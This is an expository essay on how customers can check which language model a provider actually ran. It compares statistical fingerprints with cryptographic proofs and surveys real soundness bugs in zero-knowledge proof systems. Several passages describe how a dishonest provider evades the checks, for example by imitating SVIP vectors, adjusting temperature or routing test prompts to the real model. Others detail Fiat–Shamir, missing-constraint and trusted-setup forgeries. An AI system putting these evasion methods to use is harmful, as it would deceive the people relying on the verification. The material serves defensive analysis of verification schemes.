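Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (*TOPLOC*, 2025) tested a fast way of checking which model a provider ran and observed no errors. Wang's NanoZK checks the same thing far more slowly, with an error bound of about 2^-121. The evidence for these two claims is very different, and a measured error rate can stop applying once a provider tries to beat the check. A customer therefore can't assume that the two checks are equally reliable and choose the faster one.

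### What testing can support

Suppose a check fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if n trials produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

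In one experiment, Ong and colleagues generated responses to 400 prompts with each of three models and saw no false alarms. If these responses count as 1,200 independent trials, the result supports an upper limit of 0.25% on the false-alarm rate. Supporting a limit of 2^-128 would take 3 × 2^128 trials, or about 10^39. Running them at a billion per second would take roughly two trillion times the age of the universe.

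Cryptographers instead get such bounds by counting the random choices that would let a false claim pass. In Freivalds' check, at most one in |F| choices of a random entry lets a wrong matrix product pass, and this holds for every wrong matrix, including those nobody has tried. Testing is still useful for finding software bugs, which can let false proofs through often enough to show up in a few thousand trials.

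### Statistical checks on inference

*Sable* (2026) lists four kinds of evidence that a provider ran the right model: trusted hardware, repeating the computation, statistical fingerprints and cryptographic proofs. Only the proofs rest on cryptographic assumptions alone and let anyone check the result later without the weights. The statistical methods are popular because they are much faster.

Many AI verification methods rerun the model and compare the results, but they can't demand an exact match. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely next token, and got 80 different answers because of rounding differences. The verifier therefore has to decide how much difference to tolerate.

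With TOPLOC, the provider records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. The verifier passes the finished text through the same model, which is much faster than generating it, and compares the activations. Among other tests, it rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 values have different exponents (the part of a floating-point number that sets its rough size). Honest runs on different hardware and software differed in at most 28 exponents, while runs with a secretly altered prompt differed in at least 67. Ong and colleagues chose the threshold from measurements like these. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar comparison in a network of computers with many owners, where several machines recheck each job.

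Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, checks the output tokens. The provider and verifier share the random seed, so the verifier can predict each token. When the provider is honest, over 98% of tokens match the predictions exactly. The verifier measures how far the other tokens are from its own choices.

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a provider ran the requested model, without rerunning that model. The provider uses a small neural network to compress the model's activations into a short vector. The user runs another network that turns this vector into a prediction, then compares the prediction with a label computed from the prompt and a secret. A platform trains the networks so that the prediction matches the label only if the activations came from the requested model.

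*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) builds on methods that run a model on an encrypted prompt. The user hides three extra tokens with known correct outputs in the prompt. The provider can't tell which tokens these are, so it can't run the right model only on them. The user also marks the other tokens with one of 100 noise patterns, and a small network should be able to recover the pattern from the model's output.

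| Check | Threat model | Error rates | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVIP | The provider substitutes a smaller model and may attack the check; users trust the platform | Rejects under 5% of honest queries and accepts under 3% of substituted ones | Under 0.01 s per query |
| TOPLOC | The provider changes the model, prompt or precision; the verifier has the weights | No errors in tests | 8 bytes and 0.26 ms per token; 81 ms to validate |
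| Token-DiFR | The provider changes the model, precision or sampling but shares its seeds; the verifier has the weights | Almost perfect detection of weights rounded to 4 bits, from 300 tokens at a 1% false-alarm rate | None for the provider; one pass through the model for the verifier |
| VeriLLM | The provider and most verifiers may cheat, but at least one verifier per job is honest | Detects rounded weights nearly 100% of the time; example target of at most 0.1% false alarms | About 1% of the cost of inference |
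| Pal and colleagues | The provider may cheat in any way, but the servers that share the encrypted prompt don't all collude | Recovers about 99% of noise patterns; a provider that skips one token passes with probability at most 1% | About 22 s per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, including encryption; 15 times faster than zkLLM |

Small error rates per token can add up to a large one per response. Under Pal and colleagues' rule, the user accepts a response only if the network recovers the right pattern at every token. If the network has an independent 99% chance of success at each of 128 tokens, the user would reject 72% of honest responses. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their method has "neither perfect soundness nor completeness".

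Wang and colleagues describe the chance of a false computation passing VeriLLM as negligible. That fits the cryptographic parts of the system, such as its hash commitments. For the comparison of activations, the claim depends on the assumption that rounding errors are small and average out to zero, and on thresholds that may need adjusting for different hardware. The published measurements cover one model with 7 billion parameters. VeriLLM also has to judge its verifiers, and the error rates there are much higher. In an example with six verifiers drawn from a population that is 80% honest, the vote accepts an honest verifier with probability above 92.6% and a dishonest one with probability below 12.5%. An honest participant can appeal by supplying a zero-knowledge proof.

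### When the cheater chooses the cases

A measured error rate covers only the kinds of cheating that the testers tried. In a simpler version of SVIP, the label depended only on the prompt, so a provider could work out the correct label and search for a vector that produced it, without running any language model. This attack succeeded 99.9% of the time.

The secret blocks this attack, but a provider can still learn to pass the check from examples. For one 13-billion-parameter model, Sun and colleagues found that the check withstood an attacker with up to about 400 examples under the same secret. With more examples, the attacker could train a small model to imitate the expected vectors and pass more than half the time. The platform therefore has to change the secret every few hundred queries. That interval is based on the attacks Sun and colleagues tried, so a better attack could require more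 frequent changes.

Karvonen and colleagues also compared Token-DiFR with a common method that measures how unlikely the provider's text is, on average, under the correct model. A provider using rounded weights can adjust the temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, until this average matches the expected value. The common method then did little better than chance at detecting the rounding. Token-DiFR still worked, because the shared seed leaves a provider very little choice of words.

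If a provider doesn't share its seeds, a customer can use Token-DiFR only at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. A dishonest provider could then run the right model for temperature-zero requests and a cheaper one for the rest. A provider can evade TOPLOC in a different way, by having a small model write the text and then running the large model over it once to produce a valid record.

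*One Token Is Enough* (2026), which identifies models from one-token answers, distinguishes three kinds of dishonest provider. The simplest substitutes another model. A more careful one recognises published test prompts and sends them to the genuine model, and the most capable tries to imitate the genuine model's answers to any prompt. An error rate measured against the simplest kind is little guide to the error rate against the other two.

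A soundness bound covers every strategy. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) states its bound for a provider that chooses its own requests, discards and retries proofs, and adapts its behaviour over the life of the service. But the claim it proves is weak, because at the default settings a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, in every response and still pass every time.

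### Adding bits and adding checks

Designers can strengthen a cryptographic check with relatively little extra computation. Doubling the size of the field in a sumcheck adds one bit to each number and halves the error bound. In Freivalds' check, a second random vector reduces the error bound from 2^-61 to 2^-122 and only doubles the verifier's work. With testing, halving the upper limit of 3/n on the error rate requires twice as many trials, so reducing it by a factor of 2^61 would require 2^61 times as many trials.

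Statistical checks also improve with more data. Sun and colleagues prove that SVIP's errors fall exponentially with the number of queries, as long as the queries are independent. If both error rates are 5% per query, judging a provider on 30 queries brings both rates below 10^-5.

For one pair of models, Sun and colleagues calculate a 1.7 × 10^-49 chance that a 30-query test would wrongly flag an honest provider. They use a bell-curve approximation, which is unreliable for such rare events. The exact binomial calculation with the same inputs gives about 8 × 10^-17.

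Both figures assume that errors are independent, but a cheating provider that has learned to pass one query can usually pass them all. With the attack that succeeds on 99.9% of queries against the version without secrets, it would pass all 30 about 97% of the time.

The amount of honest data also limits how low a false-alarm rate a tester can establish. Karvonen and colleagues collected about a million tokens for each configuration, enough for some 3,300 separate batches of 300. Even if no honest batch crossed the threshold, a tester could conclude only that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.1%.

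As with watermark detectors, low measured error rates soon add up over many checks. If a check accepts 3% of substituted answers, a cheater who keeps trying succeeds after about 33 attempts on average. Negligible errors stay negligible when added together. If each of 2^40 proofs has an error of 2^-128, their total error is at most 2^-88, so designers can combine many small proofs into a large system.

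### Proving only some of the answers

Proofs are slow, so a customer might ask a provider to prove only a random sample of its answers. Suppose 1% of the answers are false and the customer picks 100. The chance that the sample includes a false answer is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The provider has only a negligible chance of proving a false answer, so the customer catches it. The other 37% of the time, every answer in the sample is true, and stronger proofs would not help the customer catch the false answers outside it.

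| Share of false answers | Chance of catching one with 100 proofs | With 1,000 proofs | Proofs needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 46,050 |

To reduce the chance of missing every false answer to 2^-128 when 1% are false, the provider would have to prove about 8,800 answers.

A verifier can also save work by checking only some of the layers in each response, but NanoZK's bound doesn't cover the unchecked layers. If one of 34 layer proofs is false, checking four at random catches it about 12% of the time. If the same layer is false in 20 responses, separate random checks have a 92% chance of catching it at least once.

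The provider must not be able to predict the sample. For NanoZK, Wang suggests choosing the sample by hashing the provider's published commitments. But as with other uses of the Fiat–Shamir transform, a cheater can retry in private until the sample misses the false layer. Since 88% of samples miss it, the first attempt usually succeeds. *Seal, Then Sample* offers a safer option. The provider commits to the activations at every layer boundary before receiving a random choice of layers from outside. The service must enforce this order and prevent the provider from submitting several versions.

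Some systems use penalties to make up for weak detection. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) states that its method gives up some soundness for speed, and suggests using it for repeated queries and for providers that would lose money if caught. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a language model trained with the help of untrusted computers. Validators check the computers' work with TOPLOC, and can save time by checking random batches. The computers' owners earn rewards for valid work and pay penalties for invalid work, without knowing which batches the validators will check.

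If cheating saves one cent per answer and a verifier checks 1% of answers, a penalty of more than 99 cents makes cheating unprofitable on average. That penalty deters a provider that wants to save money, but it may not deter one that would gain thousands of dollars from a single false answer.

### Hardware attestation

A processor with hardware attestation uses its secret signing key to certify which program it ran. The provider can run the model at close to normal speed, and the customer only has to check a signature.

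Forging the signature without the key may be as hard as forging a cryptographic proof, but the guarantee also depends on the key staying secret. Someone who extracts the key can certify any false statement, and the customer will accept it every time. Wang and colleagues mention one way to extract it, a side-channel attack, in which the attacker infers secrets from indirect evidence such as how long memory operations take. Customers must also trust the manufacturer, which vouches for the device's key. Nobody can derive a bound like 2^-128 for the chance that a device leaks its key or a manufacturer misuses its position.

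Attestation can be combined with other checks. Pal and colleagues propose running their hidden-token test inside secure hardware, so that a false certificate alone would not deceive the user.

### What if the argument is wrong?

The main objection to relying on tiny bounds is that they hold only if the argument behind them is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised it about reports on whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Let X be the event that something goes wrong, and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

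P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of disaster X if its argument A is sound. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts this at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds a one-in-a-million risk. The true risk is then about a thousand times the reported one.

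For a proof of inference, X could be the event that a cheater gets a false proof accepted, and P(X | A) could be 2^-128. With the same two guesses for the second term, the total is still about one in a million, or 2^-20. Improving the bound to 2^-256 would not noticeably reduce the total.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in top journals. They also describe a flaw in the safety case for a collider at Brookhaven that no one noticed until the collider had been running for five years. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses an estimate that more closely resembles a cryptographic bound. A physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below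 10^-40, which is slightly smaller than 2^-128. The chance of an error in the reasoning behind such a figure is far greater than the figure.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For a proof of inference, the theory includes the hardness assumption. The model includes treating a hash function as a random oracle and representing the language model as a circuit. The calculations include the security proof and the software. Freivalds' check needs no hardness assumption, but programmers can still make mistakes when implementing it.

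Cryptographers usually reply that the second term is small because their main assumptions are public and heavily tested. Many systems rely on the same few assumptions, and researchers can earn a reputation by breaking one. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar remedy, in which a "red team" tries to show that a supposedly safe system is dangerous.

Ord and colleagues also recommend independent arguments for the same conclusion. A customer could ask for two proofs of each answer, one based on elliptic curves and one on hash functions. If the assumption behind each proof has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, both fail with probability one in a million. However, a mistake in a circuit that both proofs use would undermine both.

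Designers can also replace a weakened assumption. Sumcheck works with several kinds of commitment, so a provider could switch from elliptic curves to hash functions without redesigning the entire proof. A large security margin can give the provider time to switch. If a new method makes attacks a million times faster, a 128-bit system still has about 108 bits of security.

Years of failed attacks are encouraging, but they don't give a probability that the next attack will fail, and someone who finds a successful one may keep it secret. Published assumptions can also be wrong, as with Christ and Gunn's original choice of parameters. Replacing an assumption protects future proofs, but customers may already have accepted false proofs.

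A broken assumption can affect every proof that uses it, so repeating the same check doesn't reduce this risk. The formula also applies to measured error rates, where A includes the premise that future cases will resemble the tested ones. A cheater can make that premise false by changing tactics, whereas breaking a well-studied hardness assumption takes a mathematical discovery or a new kind of computer.

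## How can false proofs pass when no hard problem has been broken?

Even if no hard problem is broken, an error bound such as NanoZK's can fail because of the hash function, the circuits or the verifier's program. Most known failures of this kind are in blockchain proof systems, which share many components with proofs of inference.

### Hash functions are not random oracles

The only way to learn an output of a random oracle is to query it, but a real hash function such as SHA-256 is a short program that anyone can build into a larger one.

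In 1998, Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi designed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. Roughly, each scheme has an extra rule that reveals its secrets to anyone who supplies a short program predicting the hash function's outputs. An attacker can supply the source code of a real hash function, but no such program exists for a random oracle, so the rule never applies there. In 2003, Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai constructed interactive protocols that are sound when run live but unsound after the Fiat–Shamir transform, whatever hash function it uses.

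*Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) describes a toy protocol that illustrates these attacks. A prover chooses a circuit C, an input x and an output y, and claims to know a secret w such that C(x, w) = y. The prover sends a short digest of C and a commitment to w, receives a random string ρ of r bits, and then reveals C and w. The verifier accepts if C(x, w) equals either y or a 0 followed by ρ.

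The second condition is a deliberate weakness, but it does little harm in the interactive protocol, because the prover must fix C and w before seeing ρ and can guess ρ only with probability 2^-r. After the transform, ρ is a hash of the digest, the claim and the commitment. A cheater can choose a circuit that computes the commitment to w, applies the same hash function, and outputs a 0 followed by the result. The circuit can't contain its own digest, so the cheater supplies the digest as part of x. If y starts with a 1, the claim is false for every w, but the verifier always accepts it.

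### The 2025 attack on GKR

The early counterexamples all used protocols that their inventors had designed to fail. In early 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov published *How to Prove False Statements*, which attacks a standard protocol that combines GKR with a commitment to the prover's secret input.

GKR has a counterpart to the toy protocol's second condition. The verifier compares the claimed output with the true one at a single random point, so it accepts a false output that matches the true one at that point. Suppose a circuit has two outputs, a and b, and the prover claims that both are 0. The multilinear extension of a and b is a(1 − X) + bX. The verifier draws a random value g, and the prover must show that the extension is 0 at g.

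The attacker uses a circuit that computes some number h and outputs h and h − 1. These can't both be 0, so the claim that they are is false for every input. The extension of the two outputs simplifies to h − X, which is 0 only at X = h. In an interactive proof modulo 101, the attacker has to fix h before the verifier draws g, and succeeds only if g = h, which has probability 1/101.

After the transform, g is a hash of the claim and the commitment. The circuit can compute the commitment from the secret input, apply the hash function, and use the result as h. If g is 10, the outputs are 10 and 9, and their extension is 0 at the point the verifier tests. The attacker can finish the proof honestly because the remaining claim is true. GKR's round-by-round soundness doesn't prevent this because it depends on the verifier's questions being random and independent of the circuit's outputs.

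*Attacks on Fiat-Shamir*, a forum summary of the work, notes that the attack relies on GKR not requiring the prover to commit to intermediate values. If the prover had to commit to h first, the hash would depend on h, and the circuit would have to match a target that changed whenever h did.

Khovratovich and co-authors proved three results:

- For every hash function, there is a circuit for which an attacker can produce an accepted proof of a false statement. The attacker chooses the circuit after learning which hash function the system uses.
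- For any circuit and any desired output, an attacker can build a second circuit that computes exactly the same function, along with an accepted proof that it gives the desired output. Running a circuit on test inputs therefore can't show that it is safe.
- Some versions work even if the attacker must choose the circuit without knowing the cryptographic components. These need either a very deep circuit or extra assumptions about the components, which Khovratovich and co-authors consider reasonable.

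They say the protocol is used in practice. Arnon and Yogev call the result "particularly alarming" and say it threatens several recent proof systems, including some that secure blockchains. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier finds the result exciting in theory but doesn't expect it to break systems in practice, because the situations it covers are still highly contrived.

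The danger of the attack depends on who chooses the circuit. Sanjaya and colleagues say that GKR with the Fiat–Shamir transform is standard in proofs of model inference. But in a system like zkGPT, the customer builds the circuit from the model's public architecture, which has no step that commits to the secret weights and hashes the result, so the published attack doesn't apply directly. A service would be much more exposed if it accepted any circuit from a provider and tested only whether the circuit gave the right answers.

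One countermeasure is to prevent circuits from computing the hash function, either by restricting the circuits or by choosing a function that is hard to compute. Arnon and Yogev consider this highly impractical, because hash functions are designed to be fast and proof systems must handle large circuits.

One proposed fix adds a puzzle to the transform. The prover hashes its message to get the puzzle, solves it, and then hashes the message and the solution together to get the verifier's question. Solving the puzzle takes more steps than the circuit can perform, so the circuit can't predict the question. The verifier only has to check the solution, which is quick. The puzzles used in Bitcoin wouldn't work because a lucky guess can solve one immediately.

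Arnon and Yogev prove that their version of the transform is secure in a model where circuits can also query the random oracle. The ordinary transform is insecure in that model. However, their theorem covers only three-message protocols, and GKR has many more messages. The theorem also doesn't rule out attacks that exploit the internal structure of a real hash function.

### A public value left out of the hash

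Even with a perfect hash function, programmers can make the transform insecure by hashing too little. Suppose a model's true outputs are 4 and 9. Modulo 101, their extension equals 54 at X = 10. If the program hashes the commitment but not the claimed outputs, the random value is 10 whatever outputs the prover claims. A cheater who wants the first output to be 5 can solve

5 · (1 − 10) + 10y = 54

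and get y = 20. The false outputs 5 and 20 then pass with the honest proof. With 1,000 outputs, the cheater could choose 999 of them freely and solve for the last.

*Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems* (Dao, Grubbs and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 75 implementations and found 36 flaws of this kind across 12 proof systems. In two blockchain protocols, the flaw would have let an attacker create unlimited currency.

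OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports the same mistake in six more systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. Several of these are zkVMs, which prove that an ordinary program ran correctly. To show how serious the flaws were, OtterSec challenged readers to use them to prove a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

OtterSec suggests several reasons why programmers don't hash everything they should. Academic papers usually describe the interactive protocol, so programmers have to work out for themselves what to hash. In modular systems, each team may assume that another team's code does the hashing. Ordinary tests can miss the mistake because they use an honest prover, and random changes to a proof almost never produce a forgery. Programmers also want to avoid the computation that hashing requires. Sanjaya and colleagues point out a related drawback for model inference: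 every question must depend on all earlier messages, so a prover can't start proving one layer until it has finished the layers before it.

Sometimes the missing value is part of the proof itself. *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs* (Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov, Financial Cryptography 2026) gives an example. Suppose a verifier needs to check that E₁ and E₂ are both 0. It can save work by drawing a random u and checking only that E₁ + uE₂ = 0. If a cheater knows in advance that u is 10, then E₁ = 91 and E₂ = 1 will pass, because 91 + 10 is 0 modulo 101.

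In the real case, the verifier used a value u to combine KZG openings at two points, but its program computed u without hashing the two opening proofs. A cheater could solve two linear equations for those proofs and prove a false statement with certainty. Ciobotaru and colleagues warn that programmers may wrongly think a value like u needs less protection because only the verifier uses it. They found the flaw in September 2023 while auditing a verifier that the blockchain project Linea had not yet released. The maintainers of gnark, the affected library, published a security advisory and a fix that October.

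A verifier can also hash a value without checking it. Sheoran and Wik (2026), in *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK*, found that the verifier for Dusk, a private cryptocurrency, used four numbers from the proof without comparing them with the public commitments that should have fixed them. A cheater could make up the rest of the proof and then solve for one of the four. On a test network, Sheoran and Wik created 2,000 coins from nothing and sent 1,337 of them to an honest user's wallet. Three earlier audits of Dusk's software had missed the flaw. Sheoran and Wik recommend confirming, for every value in a proof, that the verifier either computes it or checks it against a commitment.

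Better tools can prevent some of these mistakes. Some libraries automatically hash everything the prover sends. Binius64 worked in a similar way but still left out the public inputs, which reached the verifier separately. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026) gives a draft specification of a general procedure that developers could share. Developers can also state exactly what they hash. *VRMaaS* (2026), a system for proving the scores that a reward model gives to a language model's answers, lists its hash inputs as the commitment to the model's weights, the identity of the request and every message from the prover. Its security argument still treats the hash function, Poseidon2, as a random oracle.

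### A missing constraint in the circuit

Many neural networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. To compute it, a circuit can take a number s from the prover, which should be 1 if the input x is positive and 0 if it is negative, and output s·x. To prevent the prover from supplying the wrong s, the circuit requires that s(1 − s) = 0, which forces s to be 0 or 1, and uses a range check to confirm that (2s − 1)x is not negative.

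If the programmer leaves out the equation, a prover can set s = 7 and turn an input of 5 into an output of 35. The range check still passes, because 13 · 5 is positive. If the programmer leaves out the range check instead, the prover can set any positive value to 0. An honest prover does neither, so tests with honest provers don't reveal the omission.

Missing constraints are the most common fault in circuits. In a 2024 survey, Stefanos Chaliasos and co-authors studied 141 vulnerabilities in systems that use short proofs. Most were in circuits, and about 96% of the circuit bugs were missing constraints. zkSecurity, a security company, describes a 2019 case in which a programmer typed "=" where the circuit language required "<==". The "=" assigned a value without constraining it, and an attacker could have used the bug to drain Tornado Cash, a service for private cryptocurrency payments.

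zkVMs have had similar faults. According to HackenProof's *Circuit Breaker*, a missing constraint in RISC Zero's zkVM let a prover confuse the two inputs of an instruction, including in division. A cheater could then have divided 20 by 20 instead of by 5 and proved that 20 divided by 5 is 1. LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* describes two separate bugs that together allowed false proofs.

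The proof system's circuit can also be correct while the program it runs has a bug. Google used SP1 to prove how few resources a secret quantum circuit needed. The program simulated the quantum circuit on 9,024 sampled inputs and counted its qubits and operations. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes how the security company Trail of Bits gave the program a malicious circuit that exploited bugs in the simulator. Google's original verifier accepted the resulting proof, which claimed that the circuit used no Toffoli gates, one of the operations being counted. The proof system was still sound, because the program really had produced that result. A provider could similarly prove a false benchmark score by exploiting a bug in the marking program.

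### A skipped step in a trusted setup

In simplified form, the verifier in Groth16 checks the equation

AB = αβ + vγ + Cδ.

Here A, B and C are the proof, v encodes the public statement, and the Greek letters come from the trusted setup. The actual values are hidden in elliptic-curve points, so the verifier can check the equation without knowing them.

The setup should make γ and δ independent random values. snarkjs, a popular setup tool, first gives both the same placeholder value and randomises δ in a later step. If the operator skips that step, a cheater can copy A = α and B = β from the public key and set C = −v. The last two terms of the equation then cancel, so it holds for any statement. For example, with α = 3, β = 5, γ = δ = 1 and v = 20, the equation becomes 15 = 15 + 20 − 20. If γ and δ were different, C would have to be −vγ/δ, which the cheater couldn't compute without knowing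 γ/δ.

According to zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, this mistake caused the first two known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits, in February 2026. An attacker emptied Veil Cash, a small privacy service, with 29 false withdrawals in a single transaction. At FoomCash, a lottery, friendly hackers took almost all the funds to protect them from thieves. zkSecurity valued the FoomCash funds at $1.4–1.5 million, while Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* (2026) gave $2.26 million.

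### Losses and near misses

The blockchain Solana had two serious flaws in its program for checking confidential transfers. Both let an attacker construct arbitrary proofs that the program would accept. The Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* covers the first flaw, and a second *Post Mortem* (2025) covers the other. According to zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program*, the second flaw could have let an attacker create or destroy tokens by manipulating encrypted fees.

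The largest system affected was Starknet, a blockchain service that relies on the stwo-cairo proof system. Sun (2026) reports in *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* that the verifier failed to hash one of the sums in a lookup argument, so a cheater could choose that sum to balance a false computation. A team of AI agents found the flaw without human direction and confirmed it by forging a proof of an incorrect multiplication.

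| System | Fault | Reported or exploited | Fixed | Money involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana confidential transfers | Two flaws that allowed arbitrary proofs | 16 April and 10 June 2025 | 2025 | No known exploit |
| Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Binius64 | Values left out of the hash | September–December 2025 | October–December 2025 | No reported loss |
| Expander, Ceno | Values left out of the hash | November 2025 | 21 January and 5 March 2026 | No reported loss |
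| Dusk | Four values never checked | 13 February 2026 | 14 February 2026 | Currency worth about $60 million; no reported loss |
| Veil Cash | Skipped setup step | February 2026 | — | 2.9 ETH stolen, about $5,000 |
| FoomCash | Skipped setup step | February 2026 | — | $1.4–2.26 million taken by friendly hackers |
| Starknet | Value left out of the hash | 5 June 2026 | Shortly afterwards | About $400 million in user assets; no loss |

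The confirmed theft is tiny, but successful forgeries can be hard to notice because zero-knowledge proofs hide the data that would expose them. zkSecurity says nobody knows whether anyone exploited an earlier counterfeiting flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash. A false proof of inference could be just as hard to recognise later.

Only an authorised prover can submit proofs to Starknet, so an attacker would also have had to control or compromise that prover. Customers relying on an AI provider's proofs of inference would lack this protection, because the authorised prover is the provider they are trying to check.

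### Machine-checked proofs

One response to these faults is formal verification, in which a program such as Lean or Isabelle checks every step of a mathematical proof. It can catch errors in published theory as well as in software. zkSecurity (2025) describes how Google researchers used the language model Gemini to find a bug in a cryptography paper on short proofs.

Kim (2026), in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*, separates three things a system's designers must prove: that the protocol has a small soundness error, that the circuit accepts exactly the valid computations, and that the commitment is binding. Much of the machine-checked work so far concerns the protocol.

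| Component | What a machine has checked | What the proof assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck | Soundness, in Isabelle | The verifier's questions are random |
| GKR | Soundness and completeness for circuits with addition and multiplication gates, in Lean | The verifier's questions are random |
| FRI | Soundness and completeness, in Lean | An early version left one supporting lemma unchecked |
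| Groth16 and five other pairing-based systems | Soundness, in Lean | An honest setup |
| Fiat–Shamir transform | Security for a class of three-message protocols, in Lean | A random oracle |
| Longfellow, a non-interactive system | Soundness of a model of its verifier, in Lean | A correct circuit, among other conditions |

The entries for sumcheck, GKR and Longfellow come from Kim's review of earlier work. Those for FRI, Groth16 and the Fiat–Shamir transform come from *Isabelle/STARK* (2026), which also supplies the missing FRI lemma.

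Theorems about a protocol don't necessarily apply to the software that people run. ArkLib, a Lean library for proof systems, covers sumcheck, FRI and WHIR, but *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) describes this work as at the abstract level. To apply the theorems to a product, developers must also prove that its code follows the protocol.

Other projects verify circuits. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security tools, lists Clean, a language for writing circuits and proving them correct in Lean. Kim also cites a library that proves that each of its compiled circuits enforces the checks assigned to it. This kind of proof would rule out the missing ReLU constraint if the specification describes ReLU correctly.

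A machine-checked theorem can also be true of a faulty circuit. Kim studies circuits that check updates to a Merkle tree by recomputing a chain of hashes. One constraint requires each hash in the chain to match the next input. Values filled in by an honest program satisfy this constraint automatically, so a theorem about honestly prepared inputs would still hold if the programmer had left the constraint out. A cheater can fill in the values differently, so Kim proves a stronger result that covers any input the prover supplies.

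Kim proves that stronger result on paper, and Isabelle checks only some of the steps leading to it. The result assumes that the parts of the circuit that compute hashes are correct, and all the error bounds apply to the interactive protocol, before the Fiat–Shamir transform. The hash function in Kim's implementation is not collision-resistant, so it is a separate assumption that a tree can't hold two different entries in the same place. AI systems drafted the paper's proofs and wrote the Isabelle code under Kim's direction. Isabelle's checks don't depend on who wrote the formal steps, but someone still needs to read the steps on paper carefully.

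Starknet's flaw shows why partial verification isn't enough. Sun reports that some of Starknet's circuits had formal proofs in Lean, and that zkSecurity had audited an earlier version of the system. The audited version, from July 2025, hashed the sum that was later involved in the flaw. In June 2026, programmers accidentally left that sum out of the hash when they reorganised the verifier's code.

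## What happens when a conjecture behind the error bound is disproved?

Starknet's flaw was a programming mistake that programmers could fix by hashing one more value. The problem that three groups of researchers reported in late October and early November 2025 was a false conjecture about Reed–Solomon codes, which designers of many hash-based proof systems had used to calculate the systems' bits of security.

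The systems in question use FRI or its successors, STIR and WHIR. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) lists a dozen that have adopted FRI, including SP1, RISC Zero and Starknet's prover. NanoZK's bound doesn't depend on the conjecture, because its commitments use elliptic curves.

### Testing a table at random positions

A FRI prover takes a polynomial of degree less than k and commits to a table of its values at n points. This table is a Reed–Solomon codeword. The code rate ρ is k/n, so at ρ = 1/4 the table has four times as many entries as are needed to determine the polynomial. Two different codewords agree in fewer than k entries, so they differ in more than a fraction 1 − ρ of the n entries.

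A cheater can commit to a table that isn't a codeword. A verifier who opens only a few entries can't rule out a small number of wrong ones, so FRI tests whether the table is close to a codeword. The distance between two tables is the fraction of entries where they differ. A table with few errors still determines one polynomial, or at least a short list of candidates, which is enough for the rest of the proof.

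FRI tests closeness by repeatedly halving the degree. For example, if p(X) = 3 + 5X + 2X² + 7X³ and Y = X², the even powers give 3 + 2Y and the odd powers give X(5 + 7Y). The verifier sends a random number z, and the prover commits to a table for (3 + 2Y) + z(5 + 7Y), which is 53 + 72Y when z = 10.

To check this step at x = 2, the verifier opens p(2) = 77 and p(−2) = −55. Half their sum is 11, the value of the even part, and their difference divided by 4 is 33, the value of the odd part. The new table should contain 11 + 10 · 33 = 341 at Y = 4, which matches 53 + 72 · 4. After enough rounds only a constant remains, and the prover sends it openly.

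Suppose the original table is at distance δ from every codeword, and folding doesn't bring it closer. Each random query then catches the cheater with probability at least about δ, so the cheater passes t queries with probability at most about (1 − δ)^t.

### Why designers relied on a conjecture

Folding combines two tables f and g into f + zg. The verifier relies on a proximity gap, which means that if f and g are far from the code, f + zg is also far from it for almost every z.

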